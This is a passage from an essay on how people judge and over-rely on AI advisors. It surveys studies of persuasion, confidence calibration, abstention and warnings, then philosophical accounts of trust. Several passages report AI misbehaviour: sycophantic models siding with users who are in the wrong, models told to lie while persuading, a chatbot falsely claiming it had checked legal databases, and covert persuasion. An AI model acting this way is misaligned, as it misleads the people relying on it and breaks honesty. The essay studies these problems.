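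### AI advisors and human strangers

In Experiment 4, which added human advisors, 263 adults discussed their answers with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Over all five chats, including those in which the advisor agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 65% of the time. Only the AI was more persuasive when it had a better record. On the final question, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference within the range of chance.

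This may reflect the quality of the human advisors' arguments rather than a prejudice in favour of machines. The human advisors had to defend answers the researchers had assigned them, often without understanding why the answers were right. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One explained that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A listener who hears a silly reason for a right answer has grounds to give the advisor little credit for it, and Jones and colleagues suggest that something like this happened.

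Like the donation experiment, the comparison provides little evidence about friends, whose record may include hundreds of answers instead of four. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of advisor they had. Of those who talked to the AI, 94% recognised it as one, but those who talked to a person could not tell, and 53% of them guessed that they had talked to an AI. Their guesses made no clear difference to how often the person persuaded them. The experiment therefore compares what GPT-5 writes with what strangers write.

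All four experiments share other limits. The researchers told the advisors to persuade and allowed the AI to lie, whereas an ordinary assistant usually errs by accident and may admit doubt. Nobody earned money for right answers. In Experiment 1 the chats lasted little more than a minute on average, and the questions were puzzles with no personal importance. People might be more careful with questions about a rash or a loan, though they might also know even less about those subjects.

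Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high, falls when people see errors, and rises little when they see successes. In Experiment 4, the AI won 83% of its first disagreements, before it had any record, which left little room for a rise. The evidence that successes add little trust is less clear. In Experiment 3, the always-right assistant persuaded 67% of students who had received feedback and 38% of those who had not, so feedback confirming its answers seems to have made it more persuasive. An exploratory comparison in Experiment 4 also found a rise from 74% to 90%.

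### Signs of reliability when nobody supplies the answer

Earlier psychologists had found that people can sometimes judge an advisor without feedback. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people guessed when historical events happened and received advice as a date with a range around it. A very wide range, or a guess of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution, suggests that the advisor doesn't know. A guess of 1778 may fit something the listener half remembers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people come to trust advisors who confidently agree with them, which works if those people are usually right.

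The new experiments removed much of this information. Participants had only two possible answers, so no guess could be far off. They were also wrong on two of the first four questions, and the advisor agreed with them on two, so agreement didn't help them judge the advisor.

Knowledge of the subject still helped a little. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point over one arguing for a falsehood when the listener was 50% confident, and about 17 points when the listener was 90% confident. People who know the answer can see what is wrong with an argument against it. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know.

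Even participants who noticed errors learned little about the advisor. In Experiment 2, participants whose assistant was always wrong often resisted its advice in the early chats, but on the last question they followed it as readily as other participants followed theirs. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

Another possible test is to argue back. Across the experiments, AI advisors gave way in 8% of the conversations in which they were defending a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they were defending the truth. Giving way was therefore strong evidence that the advisor was wrong, with a likelihood ratio of more than 100. But it was rare, and nearly half of the cases came from a single question about sourdough. GPT-5 never gave way in 702 conversations. The result is also unlikely to carry over to everyday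 use, where a sycophantic assistant may abandon a right answer to please the person asking.

An assistant's explanations can make even its wrong advice look better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, and explanations did not measurably help them tell good advice from bad. Looking at the underlying evidence may work differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who more often used the evidence behind an answer reported relying on the AI less, while those who more often used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence. Still, if the resident opens the newspaper article that the assistant cites, they learn something that the assistant's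 summary could not have told them.

### Why familiar ways of judging a source fail

Besides style and spot checks on familiar topics, Magnus argues that three other ways of deciding whether to believe a source also work badly with chatbots. One is to rely on the source's authority, which Magnus says a chatbot cannot have because it produces sentences without regard to whether they are true. In 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases. It had no access to such databases, the cases did not exist, and a judge fined him and a colleague.

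Common sense is more useful, but only for rejecting claims. ChatGPT once told Magnus that a principle called the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can see that two of the names don't match. A plausible claim is harder to judge. If little is at stake, it may be reasonable to believe a person who says something plausible and sounds sure of it. But Magnus argues that a chatbot does not distinguish a guess from an assertion, so its confident tone gives no further reason to believe it.

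Finally, people can consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and the photograph tests support him, because the four AI models tested tended to make the same mistakes. Checking books and newspapers as well is more reliable, but he wonders why someone who does that needs the chatbot at all. One reason is that it can find the relevant page of a long report in seconds, which the reader can then check.

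Magnus's case against authority has dated the most. Many assistants can now search databases and link to what they find, although the links don't always support the claims. A source can also be reliable without caring about truth, as a thermometer is. His objection to accuracy figures for chatbots is better. He points out that accuracy varies with the model, the topic and the wording of the question, and that developers keep changing the models. Thermometers don't have that last problem, because manufacturers don't alter them after they are sold.

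### Models' stated confidence

Researchers can test whether a chatbot distinguishes guesses from knowledge by asking it how sure it is. If its stated confidence matched its accuracy, users could judge how much to trust an answer without feedback on whether its earlier answers were right.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered arithmetic, spatial puzzles, exact words from well-known books, and facts that no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of

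(p − y)²

where p is the probability the model gave its answer, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. With four options, someone who guesses at random and honestly says "25%" every time would expect a score of 0.1875.

The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration, and one volunteer is weak evidence for how models compare with people. But the models differ enough to matter to anyone who takes their percentages at face value.

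Models that report the same confidence can differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both 98% confident on average, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was 89% confident and right 97% of the time. Sánchez also had six companies' models answer questions from a folder of financial documents. Adding irrelevant documents lowered their accuracy by between 4 and 18 percentage points. He warns that the models were equally confident on this task whether they were right or wrong.

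AI models can be badly overconfident on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled about 10%. Settling that many open problems is impressive, but the estimates were a poor guide to which attempts would succeed. The selection probably widened the gap, because a model that picks the problems it is most confident about will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated.

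Good calibration on average would not be enough for most users. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six leading models judge an author's age, tested whether each model was more confident when it was right. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had produced it. The task is narrow, and the best models in *ConfidenceBench* did better. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was clearly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

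Training methods may be part of the problem. The same case study cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained to imitate examples tend to have well-calibrated confidence, while models trained to maximise a reward become overconfident. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that broad evaluations have found systematic overconfidence and large differences depending on how the question is worded. The resident could reasonably ask the assistant how sure it is that the clip is genuine, but an answer of "95%" should not reassure them much unless somebody has tested that model on similar clips.

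### Assistants that decline to answer

A developer could also have the assistant say nothing when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 questions right, but declines to answer 20, including 12 it would have got wrong. It then gets 72 of the remaining 80 right, or 90%. A user who believes everything it says is now better calibrated without having learned anything. This approach also works only if the assistant's confidence is a reliable guide to which answers are likely to be wrong.

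How people react to an advisor that sometimes stays silent also matters. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. One group's AI withheld its advice on two decisions chosen at random from tasks 3 to 6, while the other group's AI advised on everything. Participants never learned which answers were right, and the researchers made sure that all the advice was sound. They then compared how often people in each group changed their answers to match the advice on the last two decisions.

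The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 30% or so who rated their financial skills most highly, 38.2% accepted the advice if the AI had always given it and 53.3% if it had sometimes stayed silent. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% with occasional silence, a fall that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy before seeing advice did not predict how they would respond to silence.

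Occasional silence from the AI seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing patience with it. On questions they had first answered wrong, their acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57% early on to 41% later when it constantly gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when it was sometimes silent. Those with the sometimes silent AI also reported less mental effort, although this accounted for only a small part of the difference.

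In this experiment, the researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, so its silence carried no information, but they told participants that it would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial. The self-rated experts became more receptive for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. That helped them because the advice was sound, but they might also have become more receptive to an equally reticent assistant that gave bad advice, a case Wolczynski and colleagues did not test.

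### Recordings as feedback

The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that fake recordings also make it harder for people to learn how reliable their sources are, though this is an inference that no experiment has tested directly. If a friend and an assistant disagree about what a councillor said, and trustworthy footage later appears, the resident learns what the councillor said and also something about how reliable each source is. Without such footage, the resident may be in the position of the students in Experiment 2, who could not find out that their advisor was always wrong.

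Unreliable feedback can also blur the difference between a good source and a poor one. Imagine that one assistant is right about local events 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and that a user checks both against videos that point to the truth only 70% of the time. If the videos' errors are independent of the assistants', the better assistant will appear to be right in

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

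or 66% of cases, and the worse one in 54%. A gap of 30 points has shrunk to 12, and the user will need many more cases to notice it. The errors may not be independent, either. If an assistant bases its answers on fake clips and the user checks those answers against the same clips, every successful fake will improve its record.

The resident can no longer check the friend's claims this way either, but has known her for years and has seen many of her other claims tested without video. The resident has no such history with an assistant they started using last spring.

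The problem is mostly confined to questions about events. Nobody needs a video to check whether an assistant added up a bill correctly or gave the right closing time for the library. Events can also leave evidence other than recordings. If the councillor votes for the developer's plans and a bank record of the payment comes out in court two years later, the resident will learn whether the friend or the assistant was right. By then, they will probably have asked the assistant about hundreds of other things.

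## Over-reliance on AI advisors

Over-reliance means following a source when it is wrong and the person had, or could have had, a better answer. It doesn't depend on how often the person uses the source. Someone can sensibly look up every train time with an assistant that is nearly always right, and can over-rely on an assistant they consult once a year if they give up a correct belief for its wrong answer.

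People can also lose out by ignoring a good source. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points. Suppose a saver puts £10,000 into a fund that grows by 5% a year before fees. After 30 years she has about £40,800 if the fee is 0.2% a year and about £30,600 if it is 1.2%. If she picks the more expensive fund because she won't listen to a chatbot, she ends up with about £10,200 less.

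When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, it cut the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. The same willingness to listen helped people when the advice was good, so a useful account of over-reliance has to explain why people fail to notice bad advice.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic advisor does the most harm to people who are wrong, because it tells them they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than humans, who did so 39% of the time. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The voters had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer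 51% of the time.

Agreement from such a model is weak evidence that someone is right. Suppose it sides with 90% of people who are in the right (an invented figure) and 51% of those in the wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.51, or about 1.8, so the model's agreement should move someone from 50% to 64% sure of being right. If a franker friend sides with 80% of people in the right and 20% of those in the wrong, the ratio is 4, and her agreement should move that person from 50% to 80%.

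Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 people were randomly assigned to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI and discussed a conflict from their own lives with it over eight rounds of chat. Those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other experiment, people read a made-up dilemma and a single AI reply, and the effects were larger, about 2 points and 1.5 points. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

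The human answers in this comparison came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. People who volunteer to judge strangers' quarrels may be harsher than a friend would be. Reddit replies aren't a reliable standard for good advice either, since the experts in *When AI Gives Advice* ranked AI answers above the site's most popular ones. The 47% figure therefore doesn't measure the gap between AI models and people's own friends. But in the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, AI advisors also endorsed people's plans more often than live human advisors did.

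The objection matters less to the live experiment, which compared one AI with another. But nobody knew who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiment also measured their intentions straight after the chat, not whether they made up with anyone.

### Persuasive skill

An advisor can also mislead people by arguing well for something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to.

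The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
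|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

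The AI's main advantage therefore seems to be the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. This is understandable, since a typical 14-minute conversation leaves about 23 seconds to check each of 37 claims.

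The AI's advantage extended to small sums of real money. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. Talking with the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all their persuaders were strangers, and that AI's lead may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts.

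An AI can use this skill for false claims as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard it argue for the theory rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI.

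An assistant can persuade people without being told to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to change anyone's mind reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade. The effect was much weaker only when the researchers told the AI not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. This is encouraging, because it suggests that people respond to reasons. It also means an ordinary assistant that gives false information by mistake could be very persuasive.

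### Persuasion over eight weeks

Few people regularly debate policy with an AI instructed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

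Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Tadepalli goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies.

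The result is less reassuring about advice than about politics. A covert campaigner has to wait for the subject to come up, which may explain much of why the effect was small. But someone who asks an assistant whether to take out a loan has already raised the subject and asked for an opinion. This is more like the open conversation, except that the assistant usually has no instruction to push one answer. A wrong answer could still have a large influence.

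### Displayed reasoning

Many assistants show a series of steps before or alongside an answer, often called a chain of thought. Generating these steps lets the model do more computation and tends to make its answers more accurate. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing the steps to users also encourages undue deference. Text such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection…" makes a program seem able to weigh up a question. Users defer to it when they also believe it knows more than they do, just as they would only ask someone with the relevant knowledge to calculate a dose.

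The steps can mislead users because they may not match the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary of them. Even an accurate record of the process may contain mistakes. Lack and colleagues add that users who see a model do well on one task may assume it has a general ability, as they might with a person. A system that is good at spotting pneumonia on a chest scan may be poor at spotting a rarer disease on the same scan.

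Their paper is a conceptual argument without its own experiment, but other research gives it some support. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a user study in which reasoning steps, and summaries of them, led to high rates of trust in wrong answers. In a medical study that Lack and colleagues cite, some participants responded to an explanation that contradicted known facts by saying "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin disease, laypeople who saw explanations became more inclined to accept the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes.

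In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a small study of AI agents that operate a computer, six participants accepted a wrong result because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Two of them and four others used the process to find errors.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should not ask models to give reasons for their answers, which seems too strong. If the father with the children's medicine asks how the chatbot arrived at 5 ml, he will notice if it used the wrong weight for his daughter but not if it used the wrong dose per kilogram, and the tidy arithmetic may make him surer of the result. But the steps also give him a list of things to check, and he can check the dose per kilogram against the leaflet in the box.

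### Following personal advice

People say they act on what AI assistants tell them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests many people counted fairly small things as following advice.

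The seriousness of a problem made little difference to whether users followed the advice. More than 60% followed advice even when it was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse, and 62% did so for the problems they rated most severe. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a possible sign that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes.

People followed the model's advice even on serious problems, but this isn't yet evidence of over-reliance. Only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. If the remaining advice was sensible, people had good reason to follow it. To show over-reliance, the researchers would have had to give some people bad advice about their health or marriage, which would be hard to justify.

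The advice had no detectable lasting benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better.

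The advice may still have been useful, since a person can make a better decision about a job without feeling happier three weeks later. No group in the experiment talked to a friend, so the results don't show whether a friend would have done more good.

### Effects on friendships and independent judgement

People might also come to rely on AI so much that they see less of their friends or lose the habit of thinking for themselves. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of real people for "serious conversations". But some of these teenagers might otherwise have talked to nobody.

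The experiments that followed people over time, by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, found changes in preference more than in behaviour. Myra Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries about people's social skills because AI makes it easy to "avoid friction with other people". Any decline in those skills could take years to show up, and these studies lasted three weeks at most.

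There is even less evidence on independent judgement. Lack and colleagues cite research by Cheatle and Banks (2026), which found that when people used AI for medical diagnosis tasks, their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Some doubted correct answers, while others were sure of wrong ones. This problem arises while people are using the tool. To find out whether their own judgement gets worse, researchers would need to assign some people to use an assistant for months and others to do without, then test everyone unaided.

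### When everyone asks the same model

When friends have all consulted the same AI model, their agreement should count for less than it seems to, just as it would if they had all heard a rumour from the same cousin. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much less.

Suppose n advisors each estimate some quantity, such as the value of a house. Each advisor's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two advisors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the error in their average is

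σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the advisors were independent, this would be σ² / n. The group is therefore as good as a smaller group of independent advisors whose number is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With five advisors and an error correlation of 0.6, this comes to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, so five people who agree are worth only about 1.5 times as much as one. Adding more people whose errors are equally correlated barely helps, since a hundred are worth only about 1.7. But adding one equally accurate person whose errors are independent of the original five's raises their total from about 1.5 to about 2.5.

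The formula is exact for averages of estimates and a rough guide for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 4, and five friends each confirm it with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the friends are independent, the combined ratio is 243 and the probability rises from 20% to 98%. If together they provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent friends, the combined ratio is about 5 and the probability rises to about 56%.

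The 0.6 is an illustration, and the true correlation depends on the question and on how much each friend adds to the model's answer. The photograph tests suggested that using different models reduces the correlation less than people might hope. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found another shared weakness in how models judge sources. Bogus numbers influenced all four models tested about as much as a plausible method did, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. But three of the four were Anthropic's, so some resemblance was likely.

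### Warnings and labels

The easiest remedy is to warn people, and several teams have tested warnings against political persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two studies, with 3,208 people in total, that a general warning reduced the AI's influence. Participants read that someone can prompt a model to persuade them, so its information may be biased or selective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a simple label with a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim to persuade and quoted its instructions. The label had little effect, but the card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested.

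Warnings have had less effect on other topics. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Greubel and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice, and it steered them as strongly as it steered those who weren't told. Perhaps people can fall back on existing opinions more easily when judging a policy than when judging an unfamiliar fund.

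A warning can also make people reject good information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less successful at correcting them, and people argued back more.

Whether a warning like this helps depends on how often the advisor is right. Suppose an advisor moves people's beliefs 20 points towards the truth when it is right and 20 points away when it is wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, the average gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. A warning that cuts its influence by 28% in both cases reduces the gain to about 8.6 points, so people end up worse informed. The same warning would help if the advisor were wrong more often than right. A better warning would list the kinds of question the advisor gets wrong.

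### Changes to how people use an assistant

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, for instance by having them commit to an answer first. Lack and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, which found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance. But people tend to prefer tools that don't demand this effort, so developers have little reason to add such features.

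Answering before hearing the advice also gives people little protection against an advisor that can argue. Jones and colleagues had all their participants answer before chatting with an assistant, and many still gave up correct answers, even when the assistant had been wrong every time before. It might help more if people also wrote down their reasons, which they could then compare with the advisor's.

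Explanations have a poor record of reducing over-reliance, because they can make wrong answers look better. Showing the evidence for each claim seems more promising, but it may affect people's stated trust more than their reliance. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 participants used an interface that matched an AI's claims about academic papers to the evidence for them. They trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

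### Changes to the assistant

Developers can instead change the advisor, which requires nothing from users. When Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. These safeguards protect people more from someone using an AI to deceive them than from an AI's unintended errors.

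Researchers on the sycophancy study have found that they can modify models to be less sycophantic. Even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, according to Stanford University. But the study's participants preferred the sycophantic version, so a company that removes the flattery may lose users to one that doesn't.

Slowing an assistant down to human speed would remove much of its persuasive advantage, but few users would wait 92 seconds for a short message. Shorter answers alone may not be enough. *Just the Facts* tested an AI told to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. This roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, but the AI very probably kept at least half of its persuasive effect.

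### Second opinions

The evidence on second opinions is mostly indirect. Costello and colleagues came closest to a test when they found that a later correction reversed the effect of an AI that had argued for a conspiracy theory. But the participants didn't have to look for that correction, and a person who already believes a chatbot may see no reason to ask anyone else.

It also matters whom they ask. If two chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.6, consulting both is worth as much as consulting 1.25 independent advisors (2 / 1.6). Consulting one chatbot and an equally accurate person who has not used either chatbot would be worth two. The resident's friend is a better second opinion than another assistant on what happened in the car park, if she is describing what she remembers and has not asked an assistant about the clip.

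## Whether an AI advisor can earn trust

Warnings, forced pauses and second opinions can limit the harm when people believe an AI advisor too readily. But a good friend or a family doctor eventually earns enough trust to be believed without a check. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant where to invest £10,000. It could give a wrong answer, hide its uncertainty, or steer her towards a fund that pays its developer a commission. If it did any of these, she would want someone to be held accountable. To earn her trust, an advisor would therefore need competence, honesty, loyalty and accountability. Some philosophers think even these would not be enough, because a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can trust.

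### The argument that machines can only be relied on

The argument against trusting machines builds on Baier's distinction between trust and reliance:

1. Trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed.
2. Only something that has a will, or has made a commitment, can betray anyone.
3. A machine has no will and makes no commitments.
4. So people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it.

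The philosopher Karen Jones argued in 1996 that only things with wills can be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her view that people can rely on machinery, but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She also counted firms and government bodies as having wills. Her argument therefore rules out trusting a car, but not necessarily an AI agent that plans a trip and books the tickets. Such an agent pursues goals, but that doesn't show it has good or ill will toward anyone, since a chess program also pursues goals and has neither toward its opponent.

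Goodwill is also a weak basis for an account of trust. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones later gave up her own goodwill account because she worried that defining goodwill broadly enough to cover every decent motive would make it "a meaningless catchall". On her newer view, trustworthy people treat being counted on as a reason to do what is expected of them. An assistant can at least imitate this. If the father types that he is about to give his daughter the medicine, it may tell him to check the strength of the syrup. A critic would reply that his message changed the output without giving the program a reason to care.

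Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* rejects the second premise. Climbers say they trust a rope, and earthquake survivors describe feeling betrayed by the ground. For Nguyen, trusting something means relying on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A runner who tests every step across a muddy field relies on the ground but doesn't trust it. Nguyen doesn't think anyone can morally blame a rope. He compares feeling betrayed by an object to what people feel when their hands shake or their memory fails, because they had come to treat the object as part of themselves.

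This describes the trusted circle well, since its members are the sources a person has stopped checking. It does not undermine the original argument about the narrower kind of trust, in which a person expects a source to honour their dependence on it. But Viehoff (2023) points out in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that if only agents can be trusted, it becomes harder to say that people distrust a machine. Someone who suspects an assistant of favouring its developer's products seems to distrust it.

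### Trusting the company behind the advisor

Perhaps the trust belongs with the developer. Sanford Goldberg argues that people who feel betrayed by a device are really blaming its designers, and Jones defines a will broadly enough that people could trust a firm. Two well-known accounts of trust fit companies better than Baier's does.

Russell Hardin thought that people are trustworthy when it is in their own interest to take our interests seriously. The usual reason, he wrote in a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, is that "You value the continuation of our relationship". A chatbot probably doesn't value anything, but its developer has a financial interest in keeping the user subscribed.

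The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Hardin's account with an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to fantasise about. He looks after the interests they can see but ignores their interest in not being objectified, because they don't know what he is thinking. They would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew. A company that wants to keep its subscribers likewise has most reason to serve the interests they notice. The saver will notice if the assistant is slow or rude, but probably not if it recommends a fund that charges 1 percentage point a year too much.

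A company that wants people to keep using its AI advisor has a motive to make it flatter them, which can make its advice worse. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a sycophantic AI.

Katherine Hawley argues that to trust people is to believe that they have a commitment and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motive. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch, and someone else gets used to eating the leftovers. If the colleague brings less one day, the other person has no complaint, but could reasonably feel let down if the two had planned to share lunch. A company that promises impartial advice has made a commitment of this kind, while one that promises only an assistant that "can make mistakes" has committed itself to much less.

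It also matters who the commitment is to. The philosopher Andrew Kirton describes a sailor who was struggling in the water with other enlisted men after their ship sank, while the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and felt betrayed when they followed it. Likewise, a bank's chatbot that follows instructions to recommend the bank's own fund meets the bank's requirements but fails the saver.

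Trust in a company is not enough to justify believing a particular answer. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope needs to know whether that rope will hold, and she can't learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. An engineer who understands thermometers can vouch that one is working properly, but Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that no expert can give a similar blanket assurance about a chatbot. They were writing about models from 2023, but researchers still have only early methods for tracing how a model reaches an answer.

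### Whether good behaviour is enough

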